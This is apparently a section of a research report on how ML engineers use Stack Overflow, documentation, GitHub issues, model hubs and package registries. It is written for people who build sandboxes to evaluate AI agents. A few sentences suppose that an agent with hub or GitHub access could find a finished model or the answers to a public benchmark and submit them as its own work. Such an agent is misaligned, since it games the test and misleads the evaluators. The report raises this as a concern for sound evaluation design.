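Readers take code from the site as well as explanations. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied this reuse in Jupyter notebooks, which are popular for data analysis. It compared 3.8 million pieces of notebook code from GitHub with 4.2 million from Stack Overflow, and counted a match when the two were at least 80% similar and the Stack Overflow version was older.

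The study found 1,097,470 matching pairs. One piece of notebook code can match many posts, so these pairs involve only 193,248 pieces of notebook code, about 5% of the total.

Some matches are certainly copies. One notebook contains a function that turns a list into a triangular grid of numbers, with a comment linking to the Stack Overflow answer it came from. But the most frequent match, with 3,601 occurrences, is setup code that uses helper files from a Stanford course on image recognition. Students probably received this code from the course, and some then posted it in questions. Other matches are standard import lines for popular libraries, which people can type from memory.

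About 57% of the matching pieces on Stack Overflow come from questions rather than answers, which also suggests shared sources. Yang and colleagues found cases of people reusing the examples in questions and of people repairing the faulty code there. In many of the other cases, the asker and the notebook's author may have copied the same tutorial. However, the method leaves out very short pieces and misses code that people rewrote heavily, so the true amount of copying could be higher or lower than 5%.

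Whether the asker had accepted an answer made little difference to whether people reused its code. Accepted answers make up 35% of all answers and supplied 38% of the reused code. Sometimes the accepted answer was for Python 2 and the reader needed Python 3, or it solved only the asker's exact case. For one question about joining two lists, a notebook author used an unaccepted answer that could join any number of lists. A sandbox builder who stores a copy of the site should therefore keep the unaccepted answers too.

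Yang and colleagues also report an average of 7.91 quality violations per piece of matching notebook code. Most are style problems, mainly missing spaces. Of about 1.5 million violations, 7,039 concerned security, and the checking tool rated 66 of those as severe. The team scanned only matching code, so these figures do not show that copied code is worse than other code.

### Whose problems are missing

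One objection to all these studies is that the people who ask are often beginners. Experts may have harder problems that they never post, which would make the archive a poor guide to professional work.

Islam and colleagues answer this objection with reputation, the points that users earn when others vote for their posts. The askers in their sample had a median of 389 points, and the site lets users comment once they have 50. This is weak evidence of expertise. The sample included only questions with a score of at least 5, which favors askers with more points. Users can also earn points on any subject, so a web developer with many points may be new to ML. The profiles that Alshangiti's team examined are stronger evidence for the objection than the reputation figures are against it.

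Interviews are a more direct test. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) collected faults from 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub records, then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The interviewees described a variety of faults that were not in the sample, though some may appear in other Stack Overflow posts.

The team then surveyed 21 other developers about the combined list. For 13 of its 15 categories, at least half of the developers had experienced such a fault. This makes it unlikely that the public questions are only about beginners' mistakes, though it does not prove that experts have the same problems as people who post, because the list also includes faults from interviews.

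The gaps are probably largest in the work companies do after training a model. Only 1% of the questions that Hamidi's team labelled were about monitoring and 9% were about deployment, yet the practitioners surveyed about rented ML services reported trouble with each at least as often as with training. Data collection is another gap. Microsoft's ML staff ranked obtaining and managing data among their hardest problems, but Islam and colleagues left data collection out because the libraries do not do it. Forum users could seldom help with a company's private data anyway.

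Experts can still use the site without asking anything. An engineer with ten years' experience who is new to a library may have the same question as a student, and will often find that a student has already asked it.

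## Official documentation and GitHub issues

A library's maintainers publish official documentation and run an issue tracker, usually on GitHub. The documentation describes how the library is meant to work, in tutorials, guides and a reference that lists each function with its arguments. Each issue is a public thread about one bug, question or request, and together the issues record how the library behaves in practice. Maintainers often answer an issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it goes into the library. A fix can therefore be public for weeks before any release includes it.

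*Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, 2026) describes a typical issue in federated learning, where several parties ("clients") train a shared model without pooling their data. A developer set the number of clients in a configuration file, but the logs showed the program using a different number. Documentation could explain the setting's purpose, but the developer needed to know why it had no effect.

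### One setting, three names

Official documentation and GitHub issues are reliable only for particular versions of a library. For example, Transformers, Hugging Face's library for training and running models, has a setting that controls whether and when to test a model during training. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the maintainers deprecated the setting's early name, `evaluate_during_training`, in favor of `evaluation_strategy`. Maintainers deprecate a name by announcing that people should stop using it, usually some time before removing it.

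The second name, `evaluation_strategy`, was also replaced. In April 2024, muellerzr pointed out in *Deprecate evaluation_strategy to eval_strategy* (2024) that related settings such as `eval_steps` and `eval_delay` used the short form, and proposed accepting `eval_strategy` as an alternative. A reviewer preferred to move everyone to the new name, and they agreed to keep the old one for about six months, until version 4.46. By April 2025, in version 4.51.3, using the old name stopped the program with an error.

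Engineers found out about the renamed argument in different ways. In *Chapter 3 questions*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone ran tutorial code and got an "unexpected keyword argument" error that showed the old name but not the new one. The thread also contains the corrected line, which differs by one word. In another thread, *Difference between `eval_strategy` and `evaluation_strategy`*, a user had seen both names in the documentation and settled the question by opening the library's source code.

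Other people took much longer to update their code. The page for muellerzr's pull request links to corrections to courses and tutorials from May and October 2025, more than a year after the change. Anyone who copied the uncorrected code into a new installation would have got the error. AI assistants can also suggest outdated names.

An agent could fix this error offline by having Python list the arguments that the installed version accepts, where `eval_strategy` is easy to spot. The Keras conversion error that Ghadesi and colleagues describe had a similar message, but fixing it required different package versions.

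### When the documentation is for the wrong version

Transformers 5, released in January 2026, was the first major release in five years and removed many deprecated features, according to its release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. One was the `tokenizer` argument of a class for training models that turn one sequence into another. In the pull request *Whisper*, danielhanchen reports that this removal broke a public notebook for Whisper, a speech recognition model, and replaces the argument with its successor, `processing_class`. The notebook's saved output already contained a warning with the new name, so whoever last ran it had either missed or ignored the warning.

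The correct documentation page therefore depends on the installed version. An older Hugging Face page refers to `tokenizer`, while the current one refers to `processing_class`. An agent that uses Transformers 5 but reads the older page might keep trying an argument that no longer exists. Sandbox builders can avoid this because Hugging Face publishes plain-text documentation for specific versions, with links to the matching source code. The guide to moving from version 4 to version 5 is harder to store because the maintainers promised to keep updating it, so a copy from release day would lack any later additions.

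### How much warning engineers get

*Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) tracks 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods in 33 libraries. About a quarter came from ML libraries, including 52 from PyTorch, 51 from JAX, 41 from TensorFlow and 26 from Transformers. For each one, He and Xiao wrote a line of code that used it and ran that line on successive releases until it failed.

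In 68.6% of cases the old code still ran in the release that announced the deprecation. In the other 31.4% it had already stopped working, so engineers who upgraded got an error with no transition period. Announcements can also be hard to find. Only 38 of the 165 changelogs (lists of changes in a release) that He and Xiao sampled had a section for deprecations.

Changing the name is not always enough, because the replacement may take different arguments. This was true of 41% of the functions whose arguments He and Xiao could compare. For methods, 80% of replacements were in the same module (usually a single file) as the original, compared with 56% for functions and 39% for classes. An agent that reads the installed source code would therefore have a good chance of finding a replacement method, but less chance of finding a replacement class.

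These figures probably make library changes look better documented than they are. He and Xiao included a change only if the changelog gave both the old name and its replacement. They also left out changes to a single argument, such as the two in Transformers.

Some changes produce no error. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of the ML library scikit-learn, which changed the default value of its gamma setting from "auto" to "scale" between versions 0.21 and 0.22. Gamma controls how far the influence of a single training example extends in some models. Code that relied on the default kept running but could produce a different model. According to *PCREQ* (2025), an earlier study by Montandon and colleagues found that 79% of such default-value changes in scikit-learn affected training or evaluation. The documentation for each version lists the defaults, so a stored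 copy would contain the answer, but an engineer or agent who sees no error message has little reason to check it.

### What readers find missing from documentation

Documentation for the right version can still be inadequate. *One Documentation Does Not Fit All* (Thirimanne, Lemango and colleagues, 2025) studied Stack Overflow questions about TensorFlow's documentation. In a random sample of 1,000 TensorFlow questions, 124 were about documentation, and a keyword search found another 281. Two people labelled each of these 405 questions by what the problem was, why it arose and which documentation it concerned.

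| | Selected labels | Share of 405 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **What was the problem?** | Error or exception | 24.9% |
| | Creating a model | 9.1% |
| | Choosing parameters | 8.6% |
| | Adapting data to the required format | 7.2% |
| **Why did it arise?** | Inadequate examples | 64.3% |
| | Ambiguous documentation | 28.0% |
| | Incomplete documentation | 4.2% |
| | Documentation and code disagree | 0.5% |
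| **Which documentation?** | TensorFlow tutorials | 66.9% |
| | Third-party pages | 11.3% |
| | TensorFlow's pages on GitHub | 6.8% |
| | TensorFlow guides | 6.3% |

"Inadequate examples" mostly means that an example worked but did not cover the reader's case. One developer wanted to switch between training and validation data of different shapes, but the guide only covered datasets of the same shape. A copy of the guide inside a sandbox would have the same gap, so an agent would have to experiment or find someone who had already solved the problem.

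The two labellers classified only 0.5% of the questions, about two of the 405, as a disagreement between documentation and code. Outdated documentation is probably a more common problem than this figure suggests, because a reader whose example fails after an upgrade may report only the error, and the labellers could have put that question under another heading.

TensorFlow has separate tutorials for beginners and advanced users. To check whether they attract different people, Thirimanne and colleagues compared the Stack Overflow profiles of 392 users who had linked to a tutorial in a question. The two groups did not differ clearly in reputation or answering record. People who asked about beginner tutorials had slightly more Python experience, measured crudely as months since their first Python question on the site, but the team considers this difference inconclusive. The results give no reason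 to think that only novices need the beginner pages, so a sandbox builder shouldn't leave them out.

### Choosing between documentation and other people's reports

The programmers in the diary study by Arya and colleagues chose sources based on their question. Official sources accounted for 82 of the 215 pages they opened. Official sources also received 38 of the 75 visits for conceptual questions, such as what a component is. Some participants chose official sources because they expected them to be reliable, and one also wanted to see recent changes to the interface.

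Of 19 page visits for debugging, 12 were to forums, four were to project pages on sites such as GitHub, and none were to reference documentation. The sample is very small, but the pattern makes sense because reference pages describe correct use, and someone who is debugging wants to know what went wrong.

Participants visited reference documentation only eight times in total. They visited project pages 29 times, and more than half of those visits came from one participant who was learning Torch, which had its documentation on GitHub. Another participant found that much of the useful documentation for their technology was in source code comments. A network policy that blocks GitHub can therefore block official documentation as well as issues.

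### "How" on Stack Overflow, "why" on GitHub

Saed and colleagues found a similar division when they compared 495 Stack Overflow posts about federated learning with 9,116 issues and pull requests from 92 GitHub projects.

| Type of question | Stack Overflow (495) | GitHub (9,116) |
|---|---|---|
| How (to do or fix something) | 51.11% | 25.77% |
| Why (something happens) | 14.34% | 43.86% |
| What (something is or means) | 26.67% | 19.46% |
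| Other | 7.88% | 10.91% |

The team takes this to mean that people go to Stack Overflow for instructions and to GitHub for explanations of a particular framework's behavior. In the GitHub topic on debugging and configuration, 78% of items were "why" questions. On Stack Overflow, 83% of posts about installing TensorFlow Federated, Google's library for this kind of training, were "how" questions.

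A program assigned these labels using keyword rules and, in unclear cases, a language model. Its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 440 items (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). But "how do I fix this error?" and "why does this error occur?" are hard to tell apart, and the choice between them may depend on each site's conventions, since GitHub users report a fault while Stack Overflow users have to ask a question. Many of the GitHub items are also pull requests, which propose a change and may not contain a question.

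One of the 13 topics in the GitHub collection concerns Federated Wiki, which is wiki software unrelated to federated learning. Removing this topic would not weaken the main result, because its share of "why" items (38%) is below the GitHub average.

Version problems attracted the most readers on Stack Overflow. Older tutorials for PySyft, a federated learning library, used classes that later releases no longer had. Posts about PySyft's setup and interface changes averaged 1,861 views, the most of any of the nine topics. Posts about installing TensorFlow Federated came second, with an average of 770. The PySyft average comes from only 21 posts, so one popular post could account for much of it. The PySyft posts also had the longest median wait for an accepted answer (99 hours), and 76% never got one.

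Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Machine Learning Asset Management*, found the same concern with versions across a wider range of sites. They collected 15,065 posts about tools such as MLflow, which track datasets, models and experiments. Software environments and dependencies (the packages a program needs) were the largest topic, with 18.89% of posts, and the most common kind of solution, with 23.31%. This was the largest topic on Stack Overflow, on the tools' own forums and in code repositories. Stack Overflow had about 49% of the posts, the tools' forums 34% and repositories 17%, so a stored archive of Stack Overflow would leave out about half of this discussion.

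### Problems that start in another library

An engineer may also have to look in several issue trackers. Inference engines, programs that run trained language models efficiently, depend on many smaller libraries. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) covers seven libraries of low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs). One popular engine, vLLM, uses FlashAttention, FlashInfer, xFormers, Triton and bitsandbytes. A fault in any of these can look like a fault in vLLM, and the explanation may be in that library's tracker.

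*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorts 929 bugs from five inference engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, into 28 root causes, so a sandbox builder could not easily predict which issue threads an agent would need. Allowing access to all of GitHub would solve this, but some repositories contain the answers to test tasks.

An agent that cannot change its environment could find the right fix in a GitHub thread and be unable to apply it. In *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined 100 closed issues from TensorFlow, scikit-learn, MLflow and AutoGPT, a program built on language models. They classed 64 as AI or ML issues, and 28 of those required changes outside the main program code. Ten of the 28 involved automated testing, containers or other runtime settings, and seven involved dependencies or CUDA, Nvidia's software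 for computing on GPUs. The rest involved prompts, data or training settings.

In one TensorFlow issue, developers could not tell whether a patch improved a model's accuracy, because repeated runs gave different results. Developers in other threads dealt with such variation by repeating runs and using statistical tests. An agent needs enough computing time to do the same, whatever its network access. The sample has only 25 issues from each project, and Adnan and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

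### How long issues stay open

Several studies have measured how long issues take to close. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) reports that issues about reusing pretrained models took 40 days on average, compared with 26 days for other issues. Issues about a model's performance or output quality averaged 79 days. *What Slows Down FMware Development?* (2025) covers 26,650 bug reports for software built on large pretrained models, and those about setting up dependencies and runtime environments were among the slowest to close. For comparison outside ML, *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) covers 21,166 issues about software for running scientific workflows.

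| Source | Kind of issue | Time to close |
|---|---|---|
| *From Release to Adoption* | Pretrained models | mean 40 days |
| | Other issues in the same study | mean 26 days |
| Saed and colleagues | GPU devices and memory | median 4 days |
| | Deployment failures | median 22 days |
| | Docker containers | median 35 days |
| | Failures while running or communicating | median 270 days |
| *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* | Scientific workflow software | median 18 days, mean 191 days |

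The last row shows why a mean from one study can't be compared with a median from another. A few issues that stay open for years can make the mean ten times the median. Saed and colleagues' figures also include pull requests. The difference between 40 and 26 days is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it is modest evidence that problems with pretrained models take longer.

Closing times are also a poor measure of how long users wait for help. Someone may post a workaround within an hour, while the issue stays open until the next release. Maintainers may also close an old issue without fixing it. But closing times are long enough that an agent can count only on what people have already posted, as on Stack Overflow.

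### What a copy inside the sandbox would provide

A sandbox builder can put documentation in the container before the test starts. This would meet some of the needs above, but not those that depend on other users' experience.

| What the engineer or agent needs | Documentation for the installed version | Issue threads |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning or default value of an argument | Enough | Seldom needed |
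| The new name of a renamed argument | Usually enough, as is the installed code | Useful for the reasons |
| An example for an unusual kind of data | Often missing | Sometimes available |
| The reason a documented setting has no effect | Not enough | Needed, unless the source code reveals it |
| Library versions that work together | Official requirements only | Needed for conflicts that nobody documented |
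| A workaround for a known bug | Seldom available | Needed |
| A fix that is not yet in a release | Not available | Needed, along with access to the new code |

Builders could store issue threads too, but the date of the copy matters more than it does for documentation. Documentation is useful from the day a library version is released, while the issue tracker contains little about that version until more people have used it. If a sandbox has fixed library versions, its builder could save the threads several months after those versions came out, when users have found many of the bugs and posted workarounds. An agent that can install the newest version of each library needs live access to the threads, since the problems it meets may be only days old.

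## Model hubs, datasets and package registries

Machine learning engineers download pretrained models and many public datasets from model hubs, and software libraries from package registries.

Hugging Face is the largest model hub. It had 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's own figures. A repository is a folder that contains a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a configuration file and usually a model card (a page of documentation).

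### Deciding to reuse a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who had published models on Hugging Face. The practitioners described a similar process, in which an engineer decides whether an existing model could do the job, selects one, adapts and tests it, and then deploys it. Most fine-tuned the models they downloaded, training them further on their own data. Three said they reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own. All the participants preferred models from hubs, and some found it too much work to understand the scripts that came with models on GitHub.

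Jiang's team invited the accounts that had uploaded the most models, so the interviews show how people reuse models but not how many ML engineers do so. Two larger studies have the same limit. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular GitHub projects and *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323, but both covered only projects that already used pretrained models. As a rough sign of scale, Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Reuse is routine for many engineers, but the share of ML projects that start from a pretrained model is unknown.

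Yasmin and colleagues studied projects that reuse models and found that 52.6% reused more than one. Some of these projects let users swap one model for another, while others used each model for a different task. A sandbox with a single preinstalled model would be too restrictive for about half of the projects studied.

Projects also tend to keep the models they adopt. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases and found that projects changed their pretrained models in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, about a third as often as they changed libraries. Most of these changes added a model. A poor choice of model may therefore affect a project for a long time.

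### Finding candidates

Suppose the engineer who sorts customer messages searches the hub for English text classifiers. She gets a very long list, which she can sort by downloads or likes. Almost all of Jiang's participants considered popularity when choosing a model, and one took it as a sign that the community trusts the model.

Downloads are highly concentrated. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Friedman looked only at the 3,000 most-downloaded models on one day in July 2026 in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

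| Source | Group of models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, June 2020 to August 2025 | 2,875 models that had been in a weekly top 200 | 49.6% |
| | 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads | 97.6% |
| news.baeke.info, to August 2026 | 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) | 99.2% |
| Friedman, July 2026 | Top 10 | 24.8% of the sample |
| | Top 100 | 53.4% of the sample |

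The 2025 and 2026 figures are inconsistent. In August 2026, 85.6% of the 2.96 million repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. Longpre and colleagues had counted twice as many a year earlier. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two sources must have used different counting methods. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes the 49.6% to the 200 most-downloaded models, which is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues combined the top 200 models from every week, for a total of 2,875.

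Popularity is also weak evidence that a model is suitable. Some downloads are automated. For example, the inference engine vLLM downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its tests run, although few people use that model for anything else. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between likes and downloads. Of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and 300 MiB in size, 93% had fewer than two likes.

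A sandbox builder could store a few thousand popular models, which would cover a large share of what people download. Many of them are small. Hugging Face reports that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters (weights), which take up about 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. But by storing only a short list of good models, the builder makes part of the choice for the agent. With a live connection to the hub, the agent can choose from all the models there, but if the benchmark is public, it may find a finished model that it can submit as its own.

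### Reading the model card

A model card should describe a model's purpose, training data and performance, but Hugging Face does not require one. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 52% of 239,422 models in June 2023. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found them for 67% of 1.86 million models.

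Software that writes model cards may account for part of this increase. About 30% of the derived models in Laufer's data had cards labelled as automatically generated. When someone adapts a model and publishes the result, the new card is on average about half as long as the original model's. The median card has 238 words, which leaves little room to describe training data, test results and known faults.

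Wu and colleagues report that popular models tend to have longer cards with more code examples. This does not prove that a good card attracts users, since large companies have both the staff to write cards and the reputation to attract downloads. One exception to the pattern is SpanBERT, a language model that Jiang's team found had no card in 2022, although it had 6.9 million downloads a month, the ninth most on the hub.

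Ten of Jiang's 12 participants complained of missing details, and nine said a model's accuracy or speed often differed from what its publisher claimed. Two had sometimes followed the published steps with the same data, and even the same hardware, without getting the published result. Twelve interviews are too few to show how often such claims are wrong, but the participants were experienced users, so beginners' errors are unlikely to explain all the mismatches.

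An agent can fill some gaps in a model card. The configuration file usually lists the model type and the number of output categories, and the agent can measure accuracy by running the model. But it cannot tell from inspecting the model which texts its makers trained it on.

### Checking the licence and the size

The engineer's company wants to sell its product, so she has to check that the model's licence allows commercial use. The licence listed on the model's page may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of an original model and a model derived from it, and in 15% of them the licences differed. The derived model's licence was usually less restrictive. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same terms. Its most common replacements were the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which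 have no such conditions.

Laufer's team did not establish how many of these changes broke the original terms. An engineer who reads only the newest card could miss a restriction, so she should trace the model back to its source. An agent in a sandbox has little reason to do this if the test scores only accuracy. Some publishers also require people to accept a licence before downloading, so an agent would need an account with permission to download their files.

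Hugging Face reports that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. At two bytes per parameter, a model of the 2025 mean size takes up about 42 gigabytes, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times that much memory. Many publishers offer quantised versions, which store each number less precisely to save space. If a sandbox has one modest GPU, GPU memory may restrict the agent's choice of model more than the network policy does.

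### Loading the model

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, one function call downloads a model and prepares it for use. The library reads the model's type from the configuration file, then looks up the matching code. When Taraghi's team checked in 2023, Transformers recognised 175 types. In a sandbox that combined that version of the library with today's hub, an agent could download many newer models but not load them.

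Publishers who don't want to wait for the library to add a new type can include their own Python code in the repository. Once the user sets the required `trust_remote_code` option, the code runs on their machine with the same privileges as any other program there. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such code on five hubs.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code |
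|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% |

The 1.74% could overstate or understate the need for custom code. Siddiq's team counted any repository that contained certain file names, and some of those models may load without the extra code. But the count also gives a model with no users the same weight as a widely used one. DeepSeek-R1, the team's example of a model with custom code, had more downloads than any other model created between August 2024 and August 2025 in Longpre's data. An agent that could not run custom code would lose access to few models, but some of them would be important.

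An attacker can publish a model whose code steals passwords or opens a connection to the attacker's computer. Weights can be dangerous too if the publisher saved them in Python's pickle format, because opening a pickle file can run hidden commands. The newer safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the weights and a description of them.

Siddiq's team ran several automated checkers on the custom code. One, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with such code, but 78% of its warnings concerned a testing statement that rarely creates a risk on its own. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe ways of opening files. These warnings identify careless code, not attacks. Only three of Jiang's 12 participants mentioned security or privacy risks, perhaps because missing documentation caused them trouble more often.

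An isolated sandbox is a fairly good place to run a stranger's code, as long as it contains no passwords and cannot reach other systems. Builders who want repeatable tests should also store a fixed version of each model, because a publisher can replace a model's files without changing its name. Many projects track their models less carefully, and only 21.2% of those that Yasmin's team studied recorded their pretrained models anywhere outside the program code.

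### Adapting and testing

Yasmin and colleagues found that projects adapted pretrained models far more often than they used them unchanged. A common adaptation is to add a new output layer, as the engineer did for her ten categories. Other adaptations change the model's internal structure.

Jiang's participants typically downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned each one and compared the results. This is the best protection against exaggerated model cards, but each candidate requires another training run. An agent with access to the whole hub but only an hour of computing time may have to rely on popularity and published scores, even if it would otherwise test more carefully.

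The choice of test data also matters. If a model's training data are secret, an engineer who tests it on a public dataset cannot tell whether it was trained on the answers. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. The engineer with the customer messages avoids this problem because her test messages have never been public.

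### What Hugging Face users ask for help with

Taraghi and colleagues collected 11,175 discussions posted on Hugging Face's forum from July 2020 to June 2023. They read 455 of them closely and sorted the problems they found into 17 categories. The eight largest are listed below.

| Problem | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Using and understanding models | 14.4% |
| Training | 11.9% |
| Memory and speed | 10.9% |
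| Other companies' platforms and libraries | 9.1% |
| Tutorials and documentation | 8.1% |
| Wanting a solution to a specific task | 7.6% |
| Getting and using datasets | 6.9% |
| Output that the user cannot explain | 6.9% |

Problems occur throughout the process, as in the Stack Overflow studies. Finding a model is hard mainly for people who don't know what to look for. One beginner asked whether a system could answer questions with yes or no, and which model would be good for this. Only one of Jiang's more experienced participants had trouble finding a model.

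The team also looked for the causes of 72 problems that users said had been solved. In 42 cases the user lacked some knowledge, most often about Hugging Face's libraries, and in nine the documentation was inadequate. Missing features accounted for 12 cases and bugs for three. Better information would have prevented most of these problems. But the 72 are only about 16% of the discussions, and a forum can probably fix a gap in knowledge more easily than a missing feature or a lack of memory, so the unsolved problems may have quite different causes.

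### Datasets

Engineers who have their own data still use public datasets to compare models or to add examples of rare cases. The number of datasets on Hugging Face rose from 711,000 to one million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research. As with models, the total is a poor guide to whether a suitable dataset exists. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume on the hub, while Spanish ones make up 0.2%. Datasets that combine English with other languages account for another 29.8%, so the hub has more Spanish data than that 0.2%, but engineers have to extract the rest from multilingual datasets.

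Engineers often have to change the datasets they find before they can use them. The dataset problems in Taraghi's sample included creating and customising datasets and converting data into a form that a model accepts. An agent can do this work offline if the files are in the sandbox. Sandbox builders normally supply the data for the task, but not the extra data that an engineer might look for. Some evaluations allow agents to download models but forbid them to download datasets.

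An agent can replace some missing datasets but not others. A language model can write a few hundred invented customer complaints, which may help with a rare category, although they will probably be less varied than real ones. Medical scans or sensor readings that it invented would carry no information about the real patients or machines. A few small teaching datasets come with libraries such as scikit-learn, so an agent can use them without a network connection.

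### Packages

A typical Python project lists its libraries in a file, often called `requirements.txt`, and a program such as pip installs them. Each library may depend on others, which pip also installs, and may accept only certain versions of them. Pip looks for a combination of versions that satisfies every condition. If one library needs a version of NumPy below 2 and another needs version 2 or later, no combination works and the installation stops.

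If a project's list of libraries gives no version numbers, pip normally installs the newest compatible releases. The same list can then install different software in different months, and code that worked in December may fail in February because a release in between removed a function argument. Engineers can prevent this by recording the exact version of every library, including indirect dependencies. Pretrained models have no widely used equivalent system, as Yasmin and colleagues point out, so even a project that records every library version may not specify which version of a model it needs.

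Many ML libraries also include compiled code, which works only with a particular operating system, type of processor and often version of Python. If the registry has no ready-made file for the engineer's machine, pip downloads the source code and tries to compile it, which requires a compiler and sometimes more downloads. GPU libraries must also be compatible with the installed version of CUDA. An incompatible library can appear to install successfully and then fail when the program first uses the GPU.

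There seems to be no good estimate of how often installation fails. Registry download counts don't show whether the library then worked. Ghadesi's study of crashes includes installation questions that were viewed often and solved slowly. This suggests that some failures are widespread and hard to fix, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

A local copy of a package registry can reproduce much of this work if it includes indirect dependencies, older versions and files compiled for the sandbox's hardware. One missing indirect dependency can make a library impossible to install, even if the library itself is in the copy. Builders can test for this by installing each package in a fresh container with the outside network switched off.

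### What an agent can replace offline

An agent can often recall missing information or work it out, as with renamed arguments and shape errors. Doing so takes time and sometimes fails, especially when the information is recent or the agent does not realise that anything is wrong, but the original plan remains possible.

Custom loading code is a harder case because, as Siddiq and colleagues note, users without it would have to rebuild the model's structure by hand. An agent with the weights and a detailed description of the model could attempt this and check its work by seeing whether the weights fit and the output makes sense. For an unusual model, this might take most of the agent's allotted time.

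An agent may know a model's name, structure and published scores and still be unable to write down its weights, which are typically hundreds of millions of numbers from a long training run. It could train a smaller model on the data it has, but the result would probably be worse.

A missing compiled library is almost as serious. The agent cannot install it if the sandbox has neither the compiled file nor the source code. A capable agent might write substitutes for the few functions it needs, but rewriting a fast GPU library is a large programming job that ML engineers would rarely take on, since they can install the original with one command.

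A sandbox builder who wants to restrict the network should therefore first decide which models, datasets and packages to make available. We learn something about an agent's knowledge when it fails because it misremembered a function argument, but if it fails because the only suitable model was unavailable, a better agent with the same files would probably have failed too.

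## AI assistants and the shift away from public forums

An AI assistant can often give engineers the argument name, explanation or example they would otherwise look up, but it cannot give them a pretrained model or a compiled library. Developers now ask assistants many of their questions and post very few new ones on Stack Overflow.

### What developers report

Stack Overflow's latest annual developer survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Its main findings on looking for answers and using AI are in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026).

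| | Answer | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| **How they look for answers** | Search online | 83% |
| | Ask an AI | 70% |
| **Where they look for specific answers** | People they work with | 72% |
| | Code | 63% |
| | Documentation | 60% |
| **What they use AI for in development** | Writing code in familiar areas | 67% |
| | Debugging | 61% |
| | Deploying, running or troubleshooting live systems | 20% |

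Since 83% and 70% add up to 153%, at least 53% of respondents do both. Most developers who use assistants therefore still search the web. Searching the web can also involve AI, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results. PPC Land (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which these summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%. Some people who "search online" are therefore reading a language model's answer and never opening a page.

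Debugging was the largest class of software queries in the Bing log, and most developers who use AI now use it for debugging. Only 20% use it for deployment, which half of the practitioners surveyed about rented ML services found difficult. That figure probably understates how often people who deploy software ask an AI about it, because it is a share of all AI users, including those whose jobs involve no deployment.

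Almost half of respondents (48%) said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12% do not trust it for most work. Stack Overflow counts everyone who expressed some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. Much of that rise probably comes from a change in the question, since the 2025 version had a neutral option and the 2026 version lets people say they trust AI under certain conditions.

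Easy verification is probably rarer in ML than in other programming, because testing a new training method can take hours.

The respondents were also self-selected. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who have abandoned the site for assistants are less likely to see the survey, so the true share who ask an AI could be higher than 70%. The headline figures cover all kinds of developers, but Stack Overflow publishes anonymized individual responses, so researchers could calculate separate figures for ML engineers if the data include job roles.

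Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share using agents was 31% in 2025 and 59% in a smaller poll in April 2026. Much of this growth came after Coban and colleagues' interviews, in which nine of 18 ML developers used AI assistants to search.

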